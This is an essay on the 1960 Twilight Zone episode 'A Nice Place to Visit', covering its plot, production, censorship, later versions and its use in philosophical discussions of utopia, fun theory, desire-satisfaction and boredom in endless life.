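# "A Nice Place to Visit": the Twilight Zone afterlife where every wish is granted, and what it says about utopia

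## What happens in the episode, and where did the story come from?

"A Nice Place to Visit" is an episode of *The Twilight Zone*, the American television series of self-contained fantasy and science fiction stories that Rod Serling created and narrated. Charles Beaumont wrote the script, John Brahm directed it, and CBS first broadcast it on April 15, 1960, as the twenty-eighth episode of the first season. A thief dies and wakes in a place where he can have whatever he asks for. He takes it for heaven, tires of it within a month, and then learns he is in hell. The title comes from the common saying "It's a nice place to visit, but I wouldn't want to live there."

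### The plot

Henry Francis Valentine, played by Larry Blyden, calls himself "Rocky". Serling says in the opening narration that the nickname describes Valentine's life, which has been uphill all the way, and that he is tired of waiting for the breaks other people get. He robs a pawnshop, and a policeman shoots him in a gunfight as he tries to get away.

Rocky wakes apparently unhurt. A stout, genial, elderly man in a white suit introduces himself as Pip (Sebastian Cabot) and explains that he has instructions to guide Rocky and give him whatever he wants. Rocky starts calling him "Fatso" and suspects a swindle, though Pip knows his tastes and hobbies in detail. Rocky demands Pip's wallet. Pip doesn't carry one, but he hands over $700 from his pocket and says Rocky can have as much more as he wants.

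Rocky now assumes Pip wants him to commit a crime in return, and he keeps a gun on him all the way to a luxurious apartment. Pip tells him everything in it is free. The apartment suits Rocky's taste, with ribbed satin walls, oil paintings of pin-up girls and loud checked suits. He relaxes enough to change his clothes, but when a meal arrives he orders Pip to taste it first in case it is poisoned. Pip declines, saying he has not eaten for centuries and has forgotten how. Rocky shoots him several times, but the bullets have no effect.

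Rocky works out from this that he is dead. Since he is getting everything he asks for, he also decides that he is in heaven and that Pip is his guardian angel. Pip gives him an odd look and neither agrees nor corrects him, only repeating that Rocky can have anything he wants. Rocky asks for a million dollars and a beautiful woman, and soon has both.

Rocky goes to a casino with three women and wins every bet, making some forty thousand dollars in an hour. When he comes across a policeman, Pip shrinks the man, and Rocky enjoys tormenting him. Later Rocky asks to see some old friends who have also died. Pip says this is not possible because the place exists for Rocky alone, and nobody in it is real except the two of them.

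Rocky cannot think what good deed got him in, so Pip takes him to the Hall of Records to read Rocky's file. It lists nothing but crimes. The first is killing a small dog at age six, and the next is a minor shop robbery. After three entries Rocky is puzzled, but he decides not to worry about it. Pip tells him to telephone if he needs anything, then leaves.

A month later, Rocky still wins every game at the casino, and the women still do anything he says. He refuses his latest winnings and throws the women out of the apartment. He wishes for a pool table and one appears, but the game plays itself in his favor. It is rigged, like the casino games, and he breaks the cue in anger.

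Rocky calls Pip and asks for something he might actually lose at. Pip offers to arrange for him to lose at the casino once in a while, but Rocky turns this down because he would know about the arrangement. They also discuss robbing a bank. Synopses differ on which of them suggests it, but agree that they drop the idea because Pip would settle the result beforehand, which takes the thrill out of it for Rocky.

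Rocky tells Pip that he will go mad if he stays, that he does not belong in heaven, and that he wants to go to "the other place". Pip asks what gave him the idea that he was in heaven and tells him, "This *is* the other place!" Rocky finds the door locked and struggles to open it while Pip laughs. In the closing narration, Serling says that this scared, angry little man now has everything he ever wanted and will have to live with it for eternity.

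### Production and tone

Beaumont wrote 22 episodes of the series, according to *The Twilight Zone Interviews Chris Beaumont*, a page on a website devoted to Serling. The production first wanted Mickey Rooney, the former child star, to play Rocky. Beaumont suggested in a memo that Serling take the part if Rooney could not. Rooney was unavailable, Serling declined, and the role went to Blyden. Rooney later appeared in the series in "The Last Night of a Jockey", as another man whose wish comes true and ruins him. Cabot bleached his dark hair white to play Pip and waited three months for the color to return.

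Program Practices, the CBS department that vetted scripts for decency, objected to several of the episode's lines, according to Hal Erikson's 1985 *Twilight Zone Magazine* article on censorship. It asked that Rocky not call a girl "a broad" or "really stacked", and that he not describe a party as "a ball", since the word had more than one meaning. When a young woman who has been waiting on Rocky asks whether there is anything else she can do for him, the department wanted her to say it sweetly.

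These objections concerned Rocky's crudeness, which is most of what the viewer knows about him. Lauren James (2026), in Media Magpies' *The Twilight Zone, S1E28, "A Nice Place to Visit"*, attributes Beaumont's decision to make him so coarse to the episode's structure, which James likens to a joke with a literal hell for its punchline. The joke only works if nobody minds that Rocky is damned, so the script gives him no redeeming qualities, or even neutral ones such as homely tastes or a liking for natural scenery. He is greedy and violent, and he has bad taste in furniture. James is uneasy about this mixing of morals with class and taste, though it fits the light tone. The one virtue James grants Rocky is a surprising self-awareness. He knows that he spent his life on petty, selfish crime, and he is curious enough about his good fortune to look up the explanation.

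Serling's narration does not match this portrait. James points out that the opening dwells on Rocky's fear, exhaustion and bad luck and leaves out his spite. It would not have sounded pitying if Serling had said that Rocky *thinks* his life has been this way. James compares the openings of three other first-season episodes, "What You Need", "Escape Clause" and "The Four of Us Are Dying", which do more to prepare the audience for an unpleasant man's downfall. Rocky's could just as easily introduce a story of redemption. The closing narration returns to the same sympathetic description just as he learns that he will never get out. James suspects that Serling shaped the opening more than Beaumont did.

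The mismatch is a small flaw in a half-hour of television, but it affects how much we can learn from the story. If Rocky is simply a brute who gets what he deserves, his misery is a punishment fitted to him, and we can infer little from it about how other people would fare in his place. The Rocky of the narration is closer to an ordinary unlucky man, so his boredom is harder to dismiss as peculiar to him.

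Critics differ in how seriously they take the ending. The introduction to *The Twilight Zone Interviews Chris Beaumont* calls the script a classic that nobody can watch without a reaction. The blogger Great Books Guy (2021) reads the place as a form of "infinite meaninglessness", a self-enclosed world without limits. James is less impressed, placing the episode in the middle of the series because it only fills time until its twist. James thinks "The Chaser", a few episodes later, handles the same theme more thoughtfully, if also more objectionably. James even finds Rocky's hell fairly mild and suggests that Rocky learn a language or pick up a book, but allows that the place might change as soon as he began to cope.

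### Earlier and later versions

American radio had broadcast a story on a similar theme twenty-five years earlier. On November 14, 1935, *The Fleischmann's Yeast Hour*, a variety program hosted by the singer Rudy Vallee, presented a play by John Balderston called "The Other Place". It starred Leo G. Carroll and Colin Clive, who had played Dr. Frankenstein in the 1931 film. A recording survives in Old Hollywood in Color's *On the Set with Colin Clive*, which presents Clive's performance from that date, with Vallee's introduction, as a rare "lost" broadcast. Beaumont's final exchange depends on the same polite phrase for hell that Balderston used as his title. The overlap is suggestive, but the phrase was common, and the two writers could have chosen it independently. Beaumont was six years old in 1935, and whether he ever came across the play is an open question.

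The second radio version is much closer to the television episode. "The Land of Milk and Honey" was episode 154 of *Theater Five*, a drama series that ABC ran almost daily from mid-1964 to mid-1965. Theater Five blog's *T5#154 The Land of Milk and Honey* (2022) lists Albert G. Miller as the author, Ted Bell as the director and producer, and March 4, 1965, as the broadcast date. In its summary, the land of the title is where people go after a good and decent life, and the puzzle is how a convicted murderer got in. Rocky wonders the same thing about himself in the Hall of Records. The radio play keeps all the main elements of the television story, including the sexual innuendo and the surprise ending. The most visible change is that the dead man is a convicted murderer, whereas Rocky is a thief who dies in a gunfight.

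OTR Plot Spot's *Theatre Five*, an old-time radio website's catalog of the series, states that Miller's story had appeared earlier on *The Twilight Zone*. This was unusual because, as far as the site's compiler could tell, most *Theater Five* scripts were original and the rest seem to have come from older radio scripts. The compiler also complains that the format, about twenty minutes of drama with a commercial break in the middle, limited the writers to very simple plots. Beaumont's story would have suited this format well because it needs only a few speaking parts and everything in it leads up to one line.

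That line has since become better known from *The Good Place*, Michael Schur's television comedy of 2016 to 2020. A selfish woman arrives in what looks like heaven, believes she is there by mistake, and discovers at the end of the first season that she has been in hell all along. Michael Boyle described the similarity in a 2023 article for the film site /Film, and James makes the same connection. In Schur's hell, the characters suffer mainly because of one another, since their tormentor chose them for that purpose, while Rocky's only tormentor is Pip, who is polite until the last minute.

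The animated comedy *Futurama* parodied the episode in "I Dated a Robot", which opens with its characters watching *The Scary Door*, a spoof of *The Twilight Zone*. In the spoof, a man named Clyde Smith finds himself in a casino where he always wins, and the sketch then races through the plots of several other *Twilight Zone* episodes. The crime drama *The Sopranos* mentions "A Nice Place to Visit" in "Chasing It" (2007), and the band They Might Be Giants based an unreleased song, "Hell Hotel", on the episode.

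Donald Trump, then a New York property developer, said he got a philosophy of success from the episode. The remark comes from James S. Kunen's 1990 cover story in *People* magazine and Wayne Barrett's 1992 biography. Trump still fought hard to win and enjoyed winning as much as ever, but had realized that "maybe new victories won't be the same as the first couple". This is a milder lesson than Rocky's, because Trump was talking about wins that grow stale with repetition, while Rocky's trouble is also that he could not have lost.

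### Utopia, fun theory and wireheading

The story also bears on more theoretical questions, and discussing them requires three terms. A utopia is an imagined society or condition meant to be much better than any that exists. Fun theory is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for the study of what would make a very good future worth living in, and whether enjoyment would run out there. Yudkowsky is an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence. Wireheading means producing pleasure or satisfaction directly in the brain, whatever is happening in the world.

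The story is useful in discussions of utopia because Rocky's hell matches the paradise many people would describe if asked for a quick answer. He has unlimited money, no work, no danger and company whenever he wants it, and all of it lasts forever. After a month he asks to go to hell instead. Anyone who pictures an ideal future mainly as a place where wishes come true therefore has to explain how it would differ from Rocky's apartment, and working out such differences is a large part of fun theory's purpose. The story is less closely linked to wireheading, because Pip changes everything around Rocky but not his brain, so Rocky can still tell each time he wins that he hasn't beaten anybody.

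## Why does getting everything he asks for make Rocky miserable?

The usual moral is that getting everything you want is boring. In *Let's Make a Deal*, an essay on the devil's appearances in the series, Cappelluti likewise argues that Rocky comes to miss the possibility of failure and the thrill of risk, and that an eternity of private boredom is the worst fate.

But Rocky's afterlife differs from his old life in several ways at once. He always succeeds, and he can replace anything he loses for free. Nobody real is there except Pip. He cannot leave, and his stay will never end. He has also brought his narrow tastes with him. To see how much each of these matters, we can imagine changing them one at a time.

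### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose first that the door were unlocked. Rocky would walk out, but the apartment would be as dull as before. He discovers the lock only in the last minute of the story, after a month of growing boredom, so it cannot have caused the boredom, only the horror of the ending.

Endless time also explains only part of Rocky's misery. If Pip had told him on the first night that he was staying for a week, Rocky might well have gone home delighted, as the saying "a nice place to visit, but I wouldn't want to live there" suggests. Eternity makes his boredom far worse because he can't wait it out, but he was already bored after a month.

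"Escape Clause", a first-season episode that Serling wrote, is a useful comparison. Its hypochondriac hero, Walter Bedeker, sells his soul for immortality and a body that nothing can harm. He lives in the ordinary world among real people, and his contract lets him choose death whenever he likes. As Cappelluti recounts, Bedeker throws himself in front of trains and buses to collect insurance money, finds no thrill in it without danger, and confesses to murder so that he can try the electric chair. When the court sentences him to life imprisonment instead, he chooses death. One scriptwriter's invention is not evidence about real immortals, but Bedeker's boredom suggests that the series' writers did not think boredom required solitude or confinement.

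Giving Rocky real company is harder to imagine as a single change, because it depends on what the other people are allowed to do. If they still had to obey him, little would improve. A 2016 essay in Crisis Magazine, a Catholic publication, points out that the women give Rocky no pleasure once he knows they are there only because he wished it. James, in Media Magpies, adds that Rocky never wanted them mainly for sex. They are there to flatter him, and flattery from someone who has no choice is worth little. If the other people could turn him down or beat him at cards, he would have better company but would no longer get everything he wanted.

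James's advice about languages and books would give Rocky interests that repeated, rigged success is less likely to spoil. Reading a novel doesn't involve beating anybody, and the reader doesn't know how it ends, so a Rocky who liked novels would probably have enjoyed his month there.

### The casino

That leaves guaranteed success and free replacement, which are easiest to examine at the casino. The calculation below is only an illustration and doesn't come from the episode or its critics.

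Information theory measures an outcome's surprise in bits. If a gambler has probability p of winning a bet, a win carries −log₂ p bits of surprise, so unlikely wins are more surprising than likely ones. The average surprise over wins and losses is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Average surprise (bits) | Surprise in a win (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number on a fair American roulette wheel | 1 in 38 | 0.18 | 5.25 |
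| Fair coin | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy favorite | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Any game in Rocky's casino | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Rocky learns nothing from winning at roulette because the ball always lands on his number. The same win would be remarkable at a fair wheel, where he could have lost.

Now suppose that Pip stops fixing the wheel. Rocky can be surprised again, but he still has nothing at stake, because he can get another million dollars whenever he asks. If Pip instead keeps fixing the wheel but refuses to hand out more money, Rocky still has nothing at stake, because he never loses. His money is at risk only if Pip makes both changes. Testing the features one at a time would therefore make each of these two features look less important than it is.

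Surprise and enjoyment are different things. A coin toss carries a full bit of information and is very dull to watch. A good pool player who wins nine games in ten gets less than half a bit from each result but may love every game, because the player makes the shots. The pool table probably upsets Rocky so much because pool, unlike roulette, used to require his skill. A game doesn't always need money behind it either, since people happily play cards for matchsticks when there is somebody to beat. A fair roulette wheel might have kept Rocky amused for a while longer, but he would still have been playing against props.

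### The wish for a real risk

By the end Rocky wants something he might not get. According to Crisis Magazine, he asks about robbing a bank with some chance of getting caught, and Pip replies that he could be caught if he wished. That wouldn't give Rocky the risk he wants, because an arrest he asked for would be another granted wish.

Rocky's wish is easily mistaken for an impossible one because it resembles a wish that is impossible. Suppose a man's only wish is that at least one of his wishes fails. If Pip grants it, no wish has failed, so he hasn't granted it. If Pip refuses it, a wish has failed, so the man has got what he wanted.

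Rocky's wish is milder than that, because he wants only a real chance of failure. Pip could provide one by giving him an honest wheel and promising not to interfere with it. Rocky might even win every night by luck, and then everything he wanted would happen. But Pip could not keep his guarantee, because nobody can guarantee that all of a man's wishes will come true and also grant his wish that they might not.

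Rocky would also have to give something up. If he can telephone Pip after a bad night and get his money back, he never really lost it. He would need to ask Pip beforehand to ignore the call. On the bad night, he would then have two conflicting wishes, and an instruction to give him whatever he wants doesn't settle which one Pip should obey. Living people often make this kind of request, for instance when a gambler asks a casino to bar them from the premises. So the wish makes sense, but Pip never offers it. He proposes arranged losses instead, and Rocky sees through them.

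### Desire-satisfaction theory

Rocky's month also looks like a counterexample to desire-satisfaction theory, a well-known view that a person's life goes well to the extent that their desires are fulfilled. Pip meets almost every request Rocky makes, so by this standard Rocky should be doing very well, but he is miserable.

Its defenders can reasonably reply that Pip gives Rocky what he asks for, not what he most wants. Winning is his biggest pleasure in life, as James observes in Media Magpies. For Rocky, winning means coming out ahead when he might have lost, which is impossible when the games are rigged. His strongest desire therefore goes unmet every night, and the theory correctly implies that he is badly off. His lesser desires don't make up for this, because by the end of the month he has stopped wanting what the place supplies and is refusing his winnings and throwing the women out.

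This reply rests on more than Rocky's unhappiness. He says what he wants, turns down an imitation of it, and breaks a pool cue. Without such evidence, the reply would have to assume that every unhappy person has an unmet desire, and then no case could count against the theory. A man who got fair wins and everything else he wanted, and was still miserable, would be a problem for the theory. Rocky's story does count against the cruder idea that giving people what they ask for is enough to make them well off.

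Mitchell-Yellin, in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*, argues that we should look at values instead of desires. To value something, on this account, is to think it good, to respond emotionally to how it fares, to see reasons for doing so, and to be ready to protect or promote it. People can have desires they don't identify with, so wanting something doesn't by itself show that it gives them a reason to go on living. Mitchell-Yellin concludes that the greatest threat to meaning in an endless life is losing what one finds worthwhile, and that getting too much of what one wants is a lesser danger. This fits Rocky rather well, because by his own standards he has hardly won anything since he died, although people usually blame his misery on too much winning.

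### The Thomist explanation

The essay in Crisis Magazine explains Rocky's misery with the philosophy of Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian. Aquinas held that everyone seeks a final good that would leave nothing more to desire, though people disagree about what it is. The human will aims at goodness itself, and every created thing has only a share of goodness, so money, pleasure, honor and power cannot satisfy anyone completely. Only God can. Aquinas also thought happiness was an activity rather than a possession, and that its perfect form was contemplating God. According to the essay, Rocky has chosen things over God, and hell consists of letting him have them forever.

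The claim about activity fits the plot best, because a man whose pool table plays by itself owns something but has nothing to do.

The claim about finite goods fits less well, because Aquinas is describing perfect happiness, which "lulls the appetite altogether". Nearly everyone alive falls short of that, and many are still fairly cheerful. The argument may explain why the apartment could never make Rocky perfectly happy, but not why he can hardly stand it after a month. It also doesn't explain why he complains that the games are rigged, since rigged and honest games are both finite goods. He asks for risk and shows no sign of longing for God. A Thomist can answer that he has misunderstood what he lacks, which the plot neither supports nor rules out.

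### Boredom and endless life

The English philosopher Bernard Williams argued in "The Makropulos Case" (1973) that living forever would become intolerable for any human being. The title refers to Karel Čapek's play about Elina Makropulos, who lives for more than three hundred years by taking an elixir, then refuses another dose and dies. According to Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin's summary in *Immortality and Boredom* (2014), everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of her character has already happened to her.

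Williams's argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of desire. Some desires assume that life will continue. For example, someone can want painkillers for as long as they live and still prefer to die. A categorical desire, such as the desire to finish a book or raise a child, gives a person a reason to go on living. Williams thought that a person with a settled character would eventually run out of categorical desires. The person might develop new ones, but if these had too little to do with the old ones, the person would no longer have reason to care about a future spent pursuing them.

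Rocky's story can't test this. Three hundred years is 3,600 times as long as his month, and Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin find even three centuries implausibly short for anyone to run out of projects. A discussion on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) takes up the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's point that a limited stock of desires wears Elina out, not immortality itself. This could bring the two cases closer, because the desires open to a particular self may be far fewer than those open to people in general, and a man with very few interests might get through his quickly.

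Unlike Elina, Rocky still knows exactly what he would enjoy, but the place doesn't offer it. Bill Feathersmith, the tycoon in the later episode "Of Late I Think of Cliffordville", whom Cappelluti also discusses, is more like Elina. He has beaten all his real rivals and finds that he has no purpose, plans or drive left. Rocky would presumably cheer up at once if he were back in an honest casino, whereas Elina would be bored anywhere.

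John Martin Fischer's main reply to Williams is that people don't tire of some pleasures, such as good food, music and sex, as long as they space them out. In The Philosophers' Magazine's *Life Is Good*, Fischer borrows Kierkegaard's comparison with a farmer who rotates crops, and adds that even a life without projects could be worth choosing for its pleasures. A passenger may be bored throughout a transatlantic flight without wanting the plane to explode. Rocky, who is miserable despite having steaks and women on demand, is a poor test of this view because he goes back to the same casino for a month without rotating his pleasures. Even at his lowest, he asks to go somewhere else rather than to stop existing.

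In *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, Gorman disagrees with Fischer about boredom, arguing that it is a response to a lack of interest, not a lack of pleasure. To stay interested in something, we need fresh aspects of it to notice, judge and decide about. Once Rocky realizes that the wheel always stops on his number, he has nothing more to notice, and no decision he makes at the table matters. This explains why a man surrounded by pleasures can get bored so fast, which is hard for Fischer's view to explain.

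Gorman also distinguishes passing boredom from insurmountable boredom, in which a person correctly sees that nothing remains that could engage them. Whether an immortal would reach that point depends on individual psychology. Someone who always wanted to paint their best picture yet, or to do one good deed a day, might never run out of things to do. Rocky could try painting if Pip didn't interfere, but he can't do good deeds because there is nobody to help. His private paradise also rules out many of the projects that Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin suggest for immortals, such as curing diseases, so he loses a whole class of interests that might have made an endless life bearable.

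### Rocky's character

Perhaps, then, the fault is mostly Rocky's. James's advice about new interests implies that a better-equipped person would do well in the same apartment. Connie Rosati, a philosopher whom Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote with approval, thinks a greatly extended life would be bad for people in impoverished circumstances, and for people who have few interests and bore easily. Both descriptions seem to fit Rocky.

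The advice is harder to follow than it sounds. In *Taking Stock of the Risks of Life Without Death*, Gorman compares the pursuits that could interest a person to a personal library, and argues that needing more interests doesn't create them. Someone may badly want to enjoy opera for a grandmother's sake, go again and again, and never come to like it. Rocky could likewise ask for Russian grammars and still have no interest in learning Russian.

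His character can't be the whole explanation either. Rosati also remarks that people with narrow interests won't necessarily stop enjoying them. Rocky had the same narrow tastes when he was alive, and Serling's narration describes him as tired of waiting for the breaks, not of winning. When he died, success became certain. Most likely, he is miserable because the place makes winning pointless and he has little else to enjoy.

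Pip's employers may have matched the place to Rocky deliberately. Windsor (2019), in *Tales of Dread*, quotes the philosopher Noël Carroll's essay on *The Twilight Zone*, which defines a tale of dread as a fantasy about a punishment that fits the crime and is grimly funny. That describes Rocky's story well, since a man who spent his life taking things he hadn't earned now gets everything without earning it. If the place was designed around his weaknesses, somebody with other weaknesses would get a different hell. A new hobby wouldn't necessarily help Rocky either, because if he asked for Russian lessons, he might simply be made fluent overnight.

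## What would fun theory and writers on utopia change about the place?

If Pip's employers wanted Rocky to be happy, they would have to redesign his afterlife. People who try to design a very good place to live have found it surprisingly hard. George Orwell complained that the Christian heaven, as writers usually portray it, would attract nobody. Most writers either call it indescribable or describe gold, precious stones and endless hymns. *Fun Theory*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, quotes Orwell and applies his complaint to visions of a future with every problem solved. People who picture such a future soon conclude that nobody would want to live there.

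In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky (2002) asked whether eternal life would be boring and whether beings more advanced than humans would need artificial danger to have fun. Yudkowsky later wrote a longer series of posts on the subject, which *31 Laws of Fun* (2009) condenses into advice for anyone imagining a world where people might want to live. It opens with a couplet by Max Beerbohm in which a visitor to utopia apologizes for having mistaken it for hell, whereas Rocky mistakes hell for heaven.

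The usual heaven and Rocky's hell fail for different reasons. Under one of the laws, a utopia shouldn't be filled with things people think they ought to enjoy, such as singing hymns. Under another, authors should imagine a typical day for someone who has lived there for a while, rather than the moment of hearing the good news. A poor, exhausted peasant would be delighted to hear of golden streets and no more work, but might be having much less fun two months later. Rocky's place has no hymns, and most people would probably accept an invitation. The problem is the typical day, which Beaumont shows by jumping ahead a month.

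### "High Challenge"

Yudkowsky's law about challenge holds that making a video game easier doesn't always improve it, and that the same is true of a life. "High Challenge", his December 2008 post, starts from the familiar prophecy that machines will do all the work, leaving bored people to play computer games. But games take effort too, so somebody would write a program to play the difficult parts. One programmer would then be making the game harder while another made it easier, and it would be simpler to make it easy from the start. The player would end up staring forever at a screen that reads "YOU WIN". Rocky's pool table gives him almost as little to do.

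Yudkowsky argues that people play games for more than gold and points, because some goals are worth pursuing as well as reaching. In the post's terms, we can value a state of the world at one moment (3D) or a process that extends through time (4D). A cure for cancer is a 3D goal. Someone who had spent twenty years looking for one should still buy a finished cure from aliens for thirty dollars, because the patients' suffering outweighs the researcher's fun. But such goals are over once somebody achieves them, so they can't occupy a very long life. Rocky wants the process of playing and winning, but Pip gives him only the result.

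A commenter objected that the distinction is meaningless because our memories are physically part of the present, which therefore already includes the journey. This objection doesn't help Rocky, because he remembers a month of rigged wins. It would matter more for a man who falsely remembered winning honestly.

Yudkowsky's example of a valuable process is a race. The other runners must be real, the runner must use their own skill and willpower, and there must be a genuine chance of losing. Physics can determine the result, but the race is spoiled if some outside agent has chosen the winner. Physical law may determine where the ball lands on an honest roulette wheel just as it does on Pip's, but nobody has aimed the honest wheel's ball at Rocky's number.

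In the post, Yudkowsky argues from examples and his own preferences, and his readers' experiences differ. One reader, who had spent over a thousand hours on the online game *World of Warcraft*, attributed its appeal to clear goals, visible progress and a steady trickle of rewards. Another enjoyed a game only after failing at it repeatedly. Steady progress may therefore account for some of the fun that Yudkowsky attributes to challenge, at least for some players.

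### The laws of fun in Rocky's apartment

According to *31 Laws of Fun*, a person's life should keep getting better, and they should look forward to the improvements without knowing exactly what they will be. Rocky gets the apartment, the million dollars and the women almost at once, which leaves little room for improvement. Nearly all his pleasant surprises come at the beginning, and the one big surprise left comes at the end, when Pip tells him he isn't in Heaven.

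A kinder designer might start Rocky in a rented room with a small stake and let him work his way up. He would have to do the work himself, because if Pip delivered a slightly better apartment every month, Rocky would only have to wait. Another law is to ask what the inhabitants of an imagined future could do with their own brains, bodies and tools, rather than giving them more and more buttons that do less and less comprehensible things.

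Under the laws, designers should also avoid simplifying people's lives with artificially perfect partners, and should keep godlike beings well away from human games, because most people dislike being overshadowed. Pip interferes in every game on Rocky's side, which is arguably worse than competing against him. Yudkowsky suggests a world that runs on stable rules that are the same for everyone. Its designers would choose good rules at the start rather than keep adjusting individual lives. For Rocky, this would mean a casino with fixed odds and no Pip, which would probably improve his month more than anything else on the list.

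Some readers doubted that the laws are universal, and one thought many people would happily live in a world that broke all of them. Another pointed out that a good story isn't the same as a good life, since people love *Romeo and Juliet* without wanting to be in it. That objection is fair for the laws that are plainly advice to novelists, but weaker for the ones about challenge and improvement, which concern how the inhabitants spend their days.

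### Shortcuts and self-imposed limits

Another law, which is harder to accept, holds that offering people a way around a challenge makes the challenge feel less real, even if they always refuse to use it. If so, an honest roulette wheel wouldn't be enough for Rocky as long as he could still telephone Pip for a win.

Ordinary games seem to contradict this. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole. In his Astral Codex Ten review of *Deep Utopia*, a 2024 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Scott Alexander notes that people could take a helicopter up Everest, but everyone knows this is cheating and climbers still value the climb. A commenter on the laws mentioned speedrunning, in which people try to finish a video game as fast as possible. Some runs are made with the help of software, but they don't make unaided runs feel any less real. The commenter explained that playing by hand on the original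 machine is a natural restriction, which suggests that a more arbitrary one might not work as well. Another commenter, on "High Challenge", predicted that people with total control over a simulated world would soon tire of playing god and choose programs with built-in constraints.

Polar exploration is a better example for Yudkowsky. Lederman's *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* describes Robert Scott's expedition hauling its sleds to the South Pole in January 1912, after the motorized ones had failed, and finding Roald Amundsen's flag there. By 1926 Amundsen had flown over the North Pole in an airship, and the era of heroic journeys with skis and dogsleds was over. Lederman fears that human exploration of ideas may be at a similar stage.

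The explorers wanted to get somewhere first, and anyone with a faster machine could beat them to it, but a speedrunner wants the best time by a human player, which software can't set. A shortcut seems to do the most damage when it delivers exactly what the person wanted. Rocky wants to beat the house, and a win arranged by Pip isn't that, so a fair roulette wheel might keep some of its appeal even if Rocky could still phone Pip for a win.

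Rocky would still be worse off than the golfer, who has to face the other players after picking up the ball. Rocky would have only his own willpower, and he would need it forever. *31 Laws of Fun* similarly warns that with addictive drugs and perfect virtual worlds, one weak moment in a lifetime could be disastrous.

The place might let Valentine bind himself by rules that Pip may not break. In John C. Wright's *Golden Oecumene* novels, people can rewrite their own minds, and a "werewolf contract" lets someone else overrule them in circumstances they specify in advance. A commenter using Wright's name offered such contracts as a remedy for permanent temptation. Yudkowsky answered that some of the characters are too proud to sign one, and asked why an earlier self's decision should bind every later self. He also asked whether someone could sign a contract never to change their mind about libertarianism.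 He thought it might be better not to introduce the temptations at all.

Bostrom suggests in passing that there could be zones without the machines that rescue people, and Alexander runs into the same difficulty with this idea. A climber who falls into a crevasse in such a zone may shout that he regrets his choice and wants to be saved. He and the machines could agree on a safe word beforehand, but then somebody has to decide whether zones without safe words should be legal.

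Holden Karnofsky, in *Visualizing Utopia*, imagines a waiting room with doors to four different worlds. Everyone picks a door and a procedure for reconsidering. They might keep a pass code that lets them return at any time, or forget that the waiting room exists and find themselves back in it after ten years. Some version of the fixed term would suit Rocky. He could spend ten years at an honest casino with no telephone, where he couldn't undo a bad night but wouldn't be stuck forever.

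So Rocky could in principle bind himself if someone trustworthy enforced the rule, but his only candidate is Pip. Even if Pip promised never to rig the wheel again, Rocky couldn't check, because cleverly arranged losses would look exactly like bad luck.

### Karnofsky's survey

Karnofsky also tested whether any description of utopia appeals to most people. *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* explains that the descriptions came partly from existing writing, mostly fiction, and partly from Karnofsky. Several hundred people, recruited through the online service Positly, rated them on a five-point scale. No description averaged as high as 4. Single features scored much higher, with "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" each getting 4.5 or more.

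Most respondents were on the political left, yet they gave their highest average rating to a world organized around individual freedom and a very low one to a world organized around government. People can disagree a lot about a description, though, and one that averages below 4 may still be some people's idea of perfection.

Karnofsky thinks detailed utopias tend to sound dull because they lack conflict, homogeneous because they show everyone living in much the same way, and alien because they differ too much from the life we know. Rocky's apartment suits his own taste, down to the pin-up paintings, so it is neither homogeneous nor alien. It is still dull, and that alone is enough to ruin it.

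It also has all three of the popular features, if only because nobody else is there to starve, fight or discriminate against. A place can evidently lack these evils and still be unbearable. The winning description is even closer to Pip's offer, since people can do whatever they want without interfering with others and can afford whatever they want. But it adds strong friendships and enjoyable daily activities, and it states that everyone feels happy and fulfilled. Respondents were therefore rating a world that was happy by definition. Their scores reflect a reaction to good news, which Yudkowsky advises authors not to rely on.

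### *Deep Utopia*

Karnofsky's more moderate utopias avoid dullness by keeping careers, competition, jealousy and disappointment. Bostrom considers a harder case, where technology can do everything and human effort is no longer necessary. In Alexander's illustration, a person whispers a request for a five-hundred-story palace with a thousand servants who all look like Marilyn Monroe, and gets it. This is the kind of wish Rocky would make.

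Bostrom answers the worry about such a world in layers, each for people who want more from life than the layer below provides. The bottom layer is pleasure. Technology could act on the brain to keep everyone in bliss, so nobody would have to feel bored. Pip supplies pleasant things but never acts on the brain directly.

Bostrom next lists rich experience, such as that of art, nature and scientific truths somebody else has discovered, and he includes small comforts. The 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on a two-hundredth birthday, may be worth as much as one drunk a century earlier. Rocky could have all the tea and novels he liked, but he doesn't have the taste for them, whereas technology could refine the tastes of Bostrom's utopians.

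The next layer is activity for its own sake, including games and sports. Pool should count, but Rocky's table makes his shots for him. Artificial purpose goes further, with people deliberately taking on goals to have something to strive for. Pip makes that impossible by settling every outcome. The last layer is social ties, which create tasks that a machine can't take over, such as remembering a grandmother who wanted her own descendants to do so. Rocky has no ties of this kind, and the only real person he could form one with is Pip. Of the things on Bostrom's list, the place offers him the materials for rich experience and very little else.

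Alexander is unsure whether artificial purpose is a real solution or another kind of cheating. Suppose one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest. The climber now has somebody to save, and the first person has helped by giving the climber a purpose. Alexander finds this a little gimmicky, and prefers the example of competing in something one's community cares about, like the World Cup.

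The World Cup example is more convincing because the fans would care anyway, while the sad friend created the sadness for the climber's benefit. But a goal doesn't have to help anyone to be worth pursuing. Nobody needs Everest climbed, and people who love climbing don't feel they are cheating. An honest casino would meet this standard, since Rocky loved winning long before he died.

Alexander also doubts that sports would survive in a deep utopia. If scientists understood genes and training perfectly, a computer could tell every weightlifter exactly how much they could lift next year, and the contest would lose its excitement. This goes beyond Yudkowsky's point about the race, because knowing the result spoils the contest even when nobody has chosen the winner. Rocky's casino has both faults, since his wins are arranged and he knows they are coming. Team sports might fare better, since even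 a perfect model could give only the odds if the game depended on unpredictable gusts of wind.

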